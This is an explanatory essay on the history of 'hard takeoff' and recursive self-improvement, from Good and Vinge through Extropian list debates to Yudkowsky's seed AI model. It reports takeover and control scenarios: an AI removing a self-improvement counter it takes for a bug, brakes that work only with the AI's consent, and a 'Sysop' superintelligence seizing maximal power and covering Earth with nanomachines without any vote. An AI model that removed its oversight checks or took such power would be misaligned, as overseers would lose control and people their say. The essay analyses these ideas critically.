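# Hard takeoff: how sudden, self-improving AI has been described, and the part played by fictional catastrophes

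## What is a hard takeoff, and where did the phrase come from?

A hard takeoff is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability, or well below it, to far beyond any human in a very short time. In a soft takeoff, the same change takes years or decades. Writers call this change the takeoff, however long it lasts, and they call a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task a superintelligence. The usual reason for expecting a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

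The phrase had a glossary entry by 2001, in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length technical document by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He defined a hard takeoff as a version of the Singularity in which, "over the course of days or hours", a mind goes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence". The Singularity here means a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast or too deeply for people to predict.

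In the same glossary, Yudkowsky used "prehuman" for an infantlike AI or one at the level of a tool, so his definition of a hard takeoff allows a jump from something like a piece of software to a superintelligence within a week. He conceded that human-equivalence was "an ambiguous and arguable definition", because it depends on which threshold of competence an observer picks, but he thought strong transhumanity was "more blatant". The start of a hard takeoff is therefore harder to identify than its end. The definition also doesn't specify how long AI research will take to reach the starting point, so a person can expect human-level AI in fifty years and still expect a hard takeoff when it comes.

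A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and is built to understand and rewrite its own design. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI that stays benevolent to humans however capable it becomes. He wrote, "The first AI to undergo a hard takeoff had better be a Friendly AI," which shows why he wanted both ideas in one document.

### The idea before the phrase

The idea of runaway technical progress is several decades older than the phrase "hard takeoff". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but cautioned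 that although von Neumann used the word "singularity", he appears to have been thinking of ordinary progress and not of a superhuman intellect.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of such an intellect in 1965, in the passage that Vinge quoted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

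The date was wrong, but the argument has another gap that matters more for the later vocabulary. Although the word "explosion" suggests speed, the three steps imply only that machines would keep improving, not how quickly. Good's reasoning holds equally well whether each generation of machines takes ten years or ten minutes to design the next.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, supplied the speed. He read his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored together with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. His thesis was that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the result would be a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He named four possible routes:

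- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network that wakes up together with its users;
- an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued for speed by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He expected progress to produce still more intelligent entities on "a still-shorter time scale". He was vague about how long the transition would take. The change might come "in the blink of an eye", and he placed the post-human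 era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. He also cited a work of fiction by Greg Bear in which major changes happen within hours.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different order. To explain the strong kind, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived at high speed, would produce any human insight. The term "strong transhumanity" in the 2001 glossary recalls this distinction.

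### Who wrote "hard takeoff" first?

None of these texts contains the phrase. It appears in 1998 on the Extropians list, a mailing list of technological optimists with a strong libertarian streak, among people who argued about Vinge's essay. The economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky all wrote there. Some of them later argued on the SL4 list, which Yudkowsky set up and named after the highest "shock level" on a scale he devised. The Singularity Institute grew out of the same circle in July 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he did not mean his picture of the future as speculation: "I intend to spend my life making it real." The vocabulary therefore came from people who were forecasting an event and, in at least one case, trying to bring it about.

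The phrase came up in 1998 in a debate that Hanson organised. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. An open discussion on the list followed from 6 to 20 September. Vinge's written answers use both "hard take-off" and "soft takeoff", but explain only the soft kind, as a slow transition. The answers were in circulation by 7 September, because a post from that day quotes them (in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

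On 16 September Hanson forwarded another message to the list, Vinge's *Singularity* (1998), which sorted the possible futures into three: no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. Vinge gave no durations, but he said AI carried a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. He also offered odds, while calling the bet foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff" from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small networked devices. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Two gentler routes tied for third place. These were intelligence amplification, the gradual enhancement of human minds by machines, and "Metaman", a merging of people and networks into one larger organism. Vinge expected the Metaman takeoff to be so gentle that he recalled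 a conference-goer in 1982 saying it had happened centuries ago.

Vinge is therefore the earliest documented user of both phrases, but whether he coined them cannot be established. He used them in passing, without presenting them as new, as if he expected readers to understand them. The list had been running for years by then, so an earlier post may yet turn up, and its members also talked at conferences that left no searchable record.

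Yudkowsky's first dated use of the metaphor came a few days after Vinge's. In a reply to Finney on 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) called the enhancement of human intelligence a "Slow Horizon" with "a relatively long takeoff time". He reasoned that enhancement is a two-stage cycle, in which technology improves minds and the minds then improve the technology, while a pure AI needs only one stage. He added that the two-stage kind was "great for *stories*", because an author can still write about the people in it.

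Vinge's terms did not catch on at once. In January 1999, Brown (1999) defended much the same scenario, in which a program learns to write software as well as a human and then advances rapidly, but called it "SI apotheosis" (SI for superintelligence). In March 2000, Jones (2000), in *both denOtter and Yudkowsky*, was trying to imagine a "slow Singularity". The 2001 glossary gave "hard takeoff" its own entry, and by then people were also using both terms in conversation. Spike Jones recalled in April 2002 that a group at Extro 5, an Extropian conference, had discussed models of the singularity, "i.e. soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." His message survives in a reply by Yudkowsky (2002).

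*AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, a popular account by the newsletter writer daveshap, credits Yudkowsky with coining "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s and says that Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, clearly inspired the idea. The 1998 posts don't settle who first used "fast" rather than "hard", but the concept predates the early 2000s. Vinge used both "hard" and "soft" in print in September 1998, and in 1993 he had already written about a transition within a day or two.

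The documents don't support the claim about the films either. In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (December 1999), Yudkowsky credited the idea that enhanced intelligence feeds into further enhancement to Vinge, as far back as the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and to Good before him. He asked only whether he had been the first to suggest that the function might go to infinity, a point he had published in early 1996. The "hard takeoff" entry in the glossary refers readers to technical writing on seed AI. The fiction that does appear in the record is by Vinge and Bear. This does not prove that *Terminator* played no part, because films can influence a writer who never mentions them.

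Hanson's disappointment with the 1998 debate helps explain why a word for speed was useful. He had assumed that Vinge's singularity was a specific, testable claim. Vinge's list message reduced it to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible within a few years of further progress and that what follows will be harder to understand than past advances. In the selected posts of Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson noted that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would come, but that they were not part of his concept. "Singularity" therefore didn't specify a speed, as "takeoff" does with an adjective in front of it.

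### Vinge's definitions of 2005

Seven years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) added timescales to his terms for the transition through the singularity. In a soft takeoff "the complete transition takes years", and people may even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors".

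For reading on the soft takeoff, he pointed to two non-fiction books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Hans Moravec's *Robot*, and to Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. For the hard takeoff he gave only one title, Bear's story "Blood Music".

In 2005, Vinge called the hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" whose onset would resemble a natural disaster, or a literal explosion, more than a social or technological change. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake and judged the event "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". The comparison is fairly exact. Snow builds up on a slope and strain builds along a fault, so experts can identify dangerous places, but nobody can predict the hour. In 1993, Vinge had used the avalanche to make nearly the opposite point. He argued that because small things set off even the largest avalanche, the people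 present at the start have some freedom to shape it, though they may not know which nudge is right.

He imagined that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing success that took a form nobody intended, or as the climax of a military arms race. He called these "fun stories" that few people would want to be part of, and he did not estimate how likely each one was.

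Vinge recommended trying for a soft takeoff through intelligence amplification. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without a thought for the singularity, and it might let people keep up as the singularity approached. He admitted that it might not slow the transition. He also accepted an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", while machines designed from scratch could be less inclined to destroy. If so, amplifying human intelligence could give great power to the more dangerous kind of mind. As a partial remedy, Vinge proposed keeping the research public and spreading its benefits widely, so that a secret military programme would not be the only one.

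He did not treat the singularity as certain either. Software progress might grow only with the logarithm of hardware progress. Each tenfold gain in computing power would then add the same amount to what programs can do, and no takeoff of any kind would occur.

### The definitions side by side

The table sets out what the main writers specified up to 2007, including estimates of the same event that do not use the phrase.

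| Author | Date | Duration | Starting point | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (the Singularity) | 1993 | "a month or two (or a day or two)" | First entity above human intelligence | AI, networks, interfaces or biology |
| Vinge (hard and soft takeoff) | September 1998 | None given | Creation of superhuman intelligence | "A large variety of mechanisms" |
| Yudkowsky, in the posts of Finney and colleagues (the Singularity) | September 1998 | Between one hour and one year | An AI with transhuman scientific ability, on hardware equal to one human brain | Positive feedback, with fast new infrastructure |
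| Yudkowsky, for the Singularity Institute (hard takeoff) | 2001 | Days or hours | Prehuman or human-equivalent AI | None in the entry; it refers to texts on seed AI |
| Jones, in the reply by Yudkowsky (the "hardest takeoff") | April 2002 | The last few minutes | An emergent AI | The AI writes all the remaining software itself |
| Vinge (hard takeoff) | 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours | Not specified | Any of several paths |
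| Vinge (soft takeoff) | 2005 | Years | Open to debate | Any of several paths |

The durations range from minutes to a year, except for Vinge's soft takeoff, which takes years. The longest time in Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate is almost nine thousand times the shortest, and he said he had only an amateur's grasp of the technologies it depended on. Three years later he had dropped everything above a few days. The glossary doesn't explain why he narrowed the range, so it is safer to read "days or hours" as the description of a scenario than as the result of a calculation.

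Vinge's two definitions also leave a gap, since a six-month transition is far too long for his hard takeoff and too short for his soft one. Later usage widened "hard takeoff" to cover it. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* page, from the community that formed around Yudkowsky's later writing, defines a hard takeoff as one lasting "minutes, days, or months". It also lists the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among those who have discussed whether one is feasible. A six-month transition is therefore a hard takeoff on the wiki but not in the 2001 glossary, so two people who expect the same events can disagree about whether a hard takeoff is likely.

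### Five ideas in one phrase

The disagreement is about more than duration. When people in these debates said "hard takeoff", they usually meant several things at once: the transition is short, it breaks from the earlier trend, one project ends up far ahead of all others, self-improvement drives it, and nobody gets a warning. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

The duration of a takeoff determines how long people have to respond once it has begun. A takeoff can be short without any sudden jump in capability. For example, a capability that doubled every day would grow 128-fold in a week, along a smooth curve.

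A takeoff is discontinuous if progress jumps instead of rising gradually, even if the jump takes months. In a 1998 post titled *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to keep improving or does not, so progress is very easy or very hard and seldom in between. He allowed that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". Eugene Leitl suggested that AI might "emerge relatively explosively", because hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could make use of it. In May 2001, Sandberg (2001), a member of the same list, quoted this and asked whether there was any reason to think that the jump would be sudden and not gradual. Leitl (2001) answered, "Of course I made a hidden assumption", and protested that posts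 which spelled out every assumption would take a day to write.

The idea of one project getting far ahead has a separate history. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, used the term "singleton" for its political end state, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By September 1998 the word was familiar enough on the list for another member to joke about it. A fast takeoff makes a singleton easier to reach, since a lead of a few weeks is decisive if the transition takes days, but it does not guarantee one. The takeoff that Vinge thought most likely in 1998 was very hard and spread over a vast number of small devices, with no obvious project at its centre, and the rivals in his 2005 arms race are nearly level. Brown did not think his scenario of a large lead was the most likely future. He considered it a serious possibility only if human enhancement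 had not started first and the first program able to write software at a human level arrived late, when hardware much faster than the human mind already existed.

Most people think of self-improvement as the cause of a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky made it central, but Vinge treated it as one cause among others. He allowed for advances in biotechnology that were only indirectly connected with computer hardware, and his single example of a hard takeoff, "Blood Music", is about engineered cells. Self-improvement can also be slow. In Yudkowsky's "Slow Horizon" of 1998, intelligence raises intelligence in a loop, but he expected the methods to need years of lead time and to work well only if they began in infancy.

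The writers were least consistent about how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky (1999) described a scenario with a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, and predicted that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Vinge wrote in 1993 that the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters". Yet the same essay lists symptoms to expect in the years before, including machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. The public could therefore have decades of general warning and still not know which day the event would happen.

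The people running the system might be better placed to see a takeoff coming. The Singularity Institute glossary defines "controlled ascent" as a rule that an AI's self-improvement should not outpace the guidance of its programmers. For a very young AI, Yudkowsky suggested an automatic version in which the system saves its state and stops if a measure of self-improvement suddenly accelerates. This works only if a takeoff has a precursor that somebody can measure, at least inside the laboratory. Slow progress could also take people by surprise. Vinge expected intelligence amplification to develop slowly, but still thought, in his 1998 message, that it could "sneak up on us" out of research that the public would not think relevant.

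## How was a machine supposed to reach superintelligence in days?

The early definitions of a hard takeoff came with a mechanism, which Yudkowsky developed between 1996 and 2001. He started from the speed of computers, went on to programs that rewrite themselves, and finished with a way for such a program to gain physical power. His first version gives a takeoff of four years, so most of the reduction from years to days had to come from the later ones.

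### Faster computers, faster researchers

Vinge predicted in 1993 that each new generation of minds would arrive sooner than the last. Yudkowsky put numbers on the idea in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), a revision of an essay he first published in 1996. He took the rule of thumb that computing speeds double every two years and asked what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

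Suppose AIs reach human equivalence and take over the work of designing computers. Two years later they have doubled the speed of computers, and because they run on computers themselves, they now think twice as fast. The next doubling takes another two years of thinking, but they finish it in one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the speed is, in theory, infinite.

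Most of the change comes at the end. After ten doublings, the AIs run about a thousand times as fast as they did at the start, and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty doublings, two minutes remain. The world would therefore change beyond recognition within days, but anyone who measured computer speeds could have seen it coming for almost four years. By Vinge's 2005 definitions, the whole process would count as a soft takeoff.

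The total time is always twice the first interval. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay on Nick Bostrom's website, gives a doubling time of eighteen months, down from two years about fifteen years earlier. If the first interval were eighteen months, the takeoff would last three years.

The result depends most on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the one before, the extra difficulty would exactly cancel the extra speed, and computer speed would keep doubling every two years. Hanson made a similar objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge and returned to the subject in 2008. He pointed out that computer aids had for decades made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. The engineers' tasks had meanwhile become harder.

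The argument also rests on the assumption that research is only thinking. Engineers have to build chip factories, run them and test the chips, and a faster mind does not shorten the time a silicon wafer spends in a furnace. If each generation of chips took at least three months to manufacture, for example, the doublings could happen at most four times a year, and the explosive final days would disappear. The AIs must also replace a whole industry. Thousands of engineers and their suppliers take two years to double the speed of a computer, so a single AI that matched one engineer would make little difference.

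Some people doubted the trend itself. When Yudkowsky gave the two-year figure on the Extropians list in November 1996, Leitl replied that it was not true and that computing had already reached "the saturation zone". Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. Leitl expected a jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, then a limit in chip-etching methods, then a wait for nanotechnology.

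Even if every assumption held, the AIs would only think faster, which Vinge had called weak superhumanity. An AI would have to improve its own design to become a better kind of mind.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky took up self-redesign in his response to the 1998 debate on Vinge. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the growth of a seed AI in terms of three quantities:

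- Power is the computing hardware that the AI can use. In the short term it is constant or has a ceiling, even if the ceiling is the entire Internet.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence follows from the other two, and it also feeds back, because a smarter AI can write better code for itself and so raise its efficiency.

The AI uses its intelligence to make its code more efficient, and the added efficiency makes it more intelligent, all on the same hardware. A takeoff in days is conceivable because the AI can rewrite its code without waiting for a factory to build new hardware. Hardware becomes part of the loop later, once the AI is clever enough to improve circuit design or help with manufacturing at the molecular scale.

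Whether the loop runs away depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings. When a gain brings almost none, the AI has reached a bottleneck. It might get past this by running ten times slower, which would let it search as widely and deeply as it could with ten times the hardware. That may not be enough if the bottleneck comes from something deep in its architecture.

Yudkowsky called the threshold beyond which each gain in intelligence produces enough efficiency to yield an equal or larger gain, or at least to sustain the reaction, the "Transcend Point". He assumed that the reaction would then carry the AI to a "Singularity Point", where better hardware adds to the effect. He wrote that people disagreed about whether the reaction would then continue forever, reach infinity after a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

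A simple calculation, which is not from Yudkowsky's text, illustrates why the threshold matters. Suppose an AI makes an improvement worth 1 unit, which allows a further improvement worth k units, then another worth k², and so on. The total, 1 + k + k² + …, levels off at 1/(1 − k) if k is between 0 and 1, but grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

| k | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Level at which it stops |
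|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

After ten gains, a system with k = 0.99 is very hard to tell apart from one with k = 1, although the first will stop at 100 and the second will never stop. The calculation also doesn't specify how long each gain takes. Fifty gains take seven weeks at one a day and more than four years at one a month, so a k above 1 produces a runaway but not necessarily a hard takeoff.

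In a real system, k may change. Yudkowsky expected it, in effect, to fall towards zero at a bottleneck and to jump when the AI discovered a new kind of improvement. He thought the main bottleneck would come when the AI had to understand its own architecture, because until then it could only "optimize optimizers". A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, is a rough analogy. An optimising compiler can compile its own source code into a faster compiler, but a second pass gains little or nothing because the methods are the same. A program that understood why compilers work could invent a better method.

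How large k would be in practice is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites computer chess as a sign that exponential inputs can give merely linear progress. Hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. That conclusion depends on the Elo scale, however. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64% at any level of play, so a straight line means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year. There is no agreed unit for general intelligence, so people could dispute any measured value of k in the same way.

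In a later paper, Yudkowsky called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the same threshold, asking whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. But researchers might need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms, in which case software could not get far ahead of hardware.

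### Max More's objection

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. In his comment on Vinge, he observed that most people found the first claim hard to believe but accepted the second.

More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. His main reason was that human-level intelligence already existed, in humans, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. An AI might think faster than a person, but many people can make up for that by dividing the research among themselves. He argued that faster thinking would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence, and that a fast AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

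Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that an AI with every human ability would also have the abilities of a computer, so it would not be equivalent to a human. He imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a particular square and have the results of a million moves a fraction of a second later.

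Yudkowsky argued that people can picture a rotating object because they have a visual cortex, but they have no equivalent "codic cortex" for source code. An AI could have one, and would then perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes. *The Problem*, a recent restatement of the case, lists speed and working memory among the advantages of machines, along with the fact that people can quickly redesign a digital system even after deployment.

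Yudkowsky then strengthened More's case. He noted that all humans operate at much the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could mark a universal bottleneck. He added that "the same place as all the other sentients" would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would stall.

Yudkowsky answered that humans do not wire their own brains. Genes set up a process that does the wiring, and this process works far below the level of conscious thought. Becoming cleverer therefore does not give a person a more efficient brain, so we can infer little from the human plateau about where a mind that can rewrite itself would stop. This is a good reply to the argument from human brains, but it is not evidence for a runaway. Yudkowsky had no example of a system that had used its intelligence to make itself more efficient and kept improving.

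Yudkowsky also described a case in which More would be right for a time. A seed AI might reach human equivalence on a tenth of a brain's computing power. If it had no additional hardware and could not become more efficient than its makers, it could stay at that level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. He put the delay at ten years at most.

He wrote twice that "Max More, as I said, could be right." He still expected a sharp snap after the bottleneck. He thought it would start below human intelligence, quickly pass it, and stop only when the AI could build new technology fast. He called his claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck just a guess.

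### Why a later AI would rise faster

In this model, the amount of hardware can matter as much as the quality of the program. The worse the first AI's code is, the more room it has to grow. Yudkowsky considered a crude, almost unconscious AI that needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learned to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, matching its old intelligence would take 1% of the machine's computing power, leaving the rest free.

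In his 2001 document for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that the threshold for a takeoff depends only on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its source code. The longer researchers take to develop AI, he argued, the more computing power they will have when they succeed, so a late AI could take off at a lower level of intelligence and rise faster once it started. Later writers call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang. Brown's 1999 scenario also relied on it.

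Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make an AI easier to keep Friendly. At some point, the skill needed to build an AI would fall below the skill needed to keep it Friendly. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, people might create an AI by accident. He concluded that delaying work on Friendly AI would not make the problem easier.

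The claim about timing depends on the assumption that the extra hardware is spare. If researchers already run their systems on every machine they can afford, a new program has no idle capacity to expand into, and its abilities grow roughly in step with spending. This objection applies less to the 1998 version, in which the AI frees up capacity by using its hardware less wastefully. That version still requires that large savings remain and that the AI can find them quickly.

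### Eurisko as a precedent

The closest thing to a working example was Eurisko, a program the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and it could create new heuristics and improve old ones. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI" and credited it with promising results in areas from game-playing to computer chip design.

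Eurisko is a weak precedent for a runaway because it stalled. Yudkowsky himself cited it in 1998 as a precedent for a bottleneck, since it could not program itself to work in new domains. Its source code was not available in 2000, so other programmers could not find out how much further it might have gone.

Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote in the Singularity Institute document that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched Eurisko on. Yudkowsky compared it with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The odds were allegedly three in a million, yet Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a paper in 1946 to show that it could not happen. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk, and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

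The physicists could calculate from known physics whether the air would burn, but nobody could make a similar calculation for Eurisko, because the quantities in Yudkowsky's model had no units and he had no values for them.

### The improvements counter

As a precaution, Yudkowsky assumed a takeoff of "weeks or hours" for the design of a Friendly AI, which did not require such a calculation. He argued that designers of safety systems should be cautious in a different way from forecasters. A company planning a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic when it estimates revenue, but ten times the expected traffic when it decides how strong to make the bridge. He also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, so his cautious assumption matched his forecast.

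Controlled ascent, the rule that an AI should not outgrow the guidance of its programmers, could begin with a simple counter. Each new or improved heuristic, successful adjustment or discovery adds one to the count. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day but makes 50,000 within twenty-four hours, it pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. Yudkowsky wanted the system to check the count after every improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour".

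A more general version counts only the changes that nobody has reviewed. The programmers use a switch to approve what the system has done so far, usually at the end of the working day. At 50,000 unreviewed changes, the system stops trying to improve itself. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. If all the programmers go on holiday for two weeks, about 14,000 changes build up, which is well within the limit.

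How much warning this would give depends on how quickly the system speeds up. If it starts at its normal rate while the programmers are away, and the rate doubles every day, the count passes 50,000 on the sixth day. If the rate doubles every hour, this happens in the eleventh hour, so a takeoff that began in the evening would stop before the programmers came back to work.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the counter's weaknesses. It counts improvements without measuring their quality, and it would miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. An AI might also mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. He thought that once an AI understands its own code, a brake works only if the AI agrees with it, so slowing down has to become one of the AI's goals. Even with these precautions, he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous during a controlled ascent".

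The counter would also have trouble with the takeoff in Yudkowsky's own 1998 model. It is good at detecting a takeoff that consists of more and more small steps, but he expected the decisive event to be an insight into architecture, which the counter would record as a single improvement. It could react only to the many changes that followed.

### From thought to physical power

More's other main objection in 1998 was that an AI could become superintelligent inside a computer without yet changing anything outside it. To change the world, he wrote, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first.

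Yudkowsky's 2001 document describes a way to quickly get the nanotechnology, which here means machines that build things with molecular precision. Living cells already contain natural versions called proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. The protein folding problem is to work out that shape from the sequence of amino acids.

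According to the Singularity Institute document, the ability to solve this problem would be enough to obtain nanotechnology. The AI would design proteins that fold into useful parts, order the DNA for them from one laboratory, and have another turn that DNA into protein. The only delay would be the laboratories' turnaround time, and both services were commercially available by 2001. The AI would then use the parts to make better tools, though Yudkowsky did not spell out this step. He added that a transhuman intelligence would probably be enormously powerful without any of this, and that what a Friendly AI ought to do with such power was a separate question.

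Scientists have since solved much of the prediction problem. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, took part in CASP, a blind test of structure prediction that researchers hold every two years. For many of the proteins it came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

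Yudkowsky was right that software could predict protein structures, and people can still order DNA by mail. Almost six years after AlphaFold 2, researchers use computer-designed proteins in experiments and to develop drugs and vaccines, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular machine that can make other machines. Predicting protein structures also didn't require anything close to a superintelligence. AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system that learned from structures experimenters had spent decades measuring.

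Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is only part of the problem. An engineer who wants a molecular machine has to start with a function, find a shape that can perform it, and then find a sequence that folds into that shape. The parts then have to move, bind to one another and keep working together. Protein designers typically generate many candidates and test them in the laboratory, because some that look right on the computer fail.

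A defender of the 2001 argument can reply that human scientists with a folding program are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do with one. A much better mind might get the design right the first time. The speed of the last step depends on whether this is true, because thinking faster would not shorten the rounds of synthesis and testing. If one round takes two weeks, for example, a design that works the first time takes two weeks, and one that needs twelve rounds takes almost six months.

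## What was the Sysop Scenario, and why was it disputed?

In a 2001 document for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky described what he expected a Friendly AI to do after a hard takeoff. He called the first successfully Friendly AI above human level the Transition Guide, because its task was to get humanity from the present world to whatever came after the Singularity. It would first have to decide whether to take power.

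Yudkowsky thought that a Transition Guide had no good reason to hold back from superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get. He argued that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI has no such ancestry. He made his conclusion about the Guide conditional on power corrupting only humans, and he wanted the AI to be able to judge the question for itself.

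His best guess at what the AI would do next was the Sysop Scenario, in which one Friendly superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. A sysop, or system operator, was the person who ran a computer bulletin board in the years before the web. After a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky expected four steps:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
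2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sends microscopic machines across the whole Earth.
4. Every living person gets a choice. They can upload, which means moving their mind onto computing hardware, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, or they can stay on Earth, permanently or while they think about it.

There were about six billion people in 2001, so the shares were equal. Even without the Sun, each share would contain about as much matter as a rocky asteroid seventy kilometres across. Yudkowsky used this to answer the worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity. He argued that a superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for anyone's money.

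Nobody votes in this sequence. The offer to upload comes after the machines have covered the planet, so people can decline it but have no choice about the Sysop.

### Permissions in place of punishment

On an ordinary computer, a program writes to the disk by sending a request through an application programming interface, or API, and the operating system checks whether the program has permission. Yudkowsky imagined physical actions working the same way. People could do whatever they liked with their own matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. The attempt would fail, so there would be no crime to punish.

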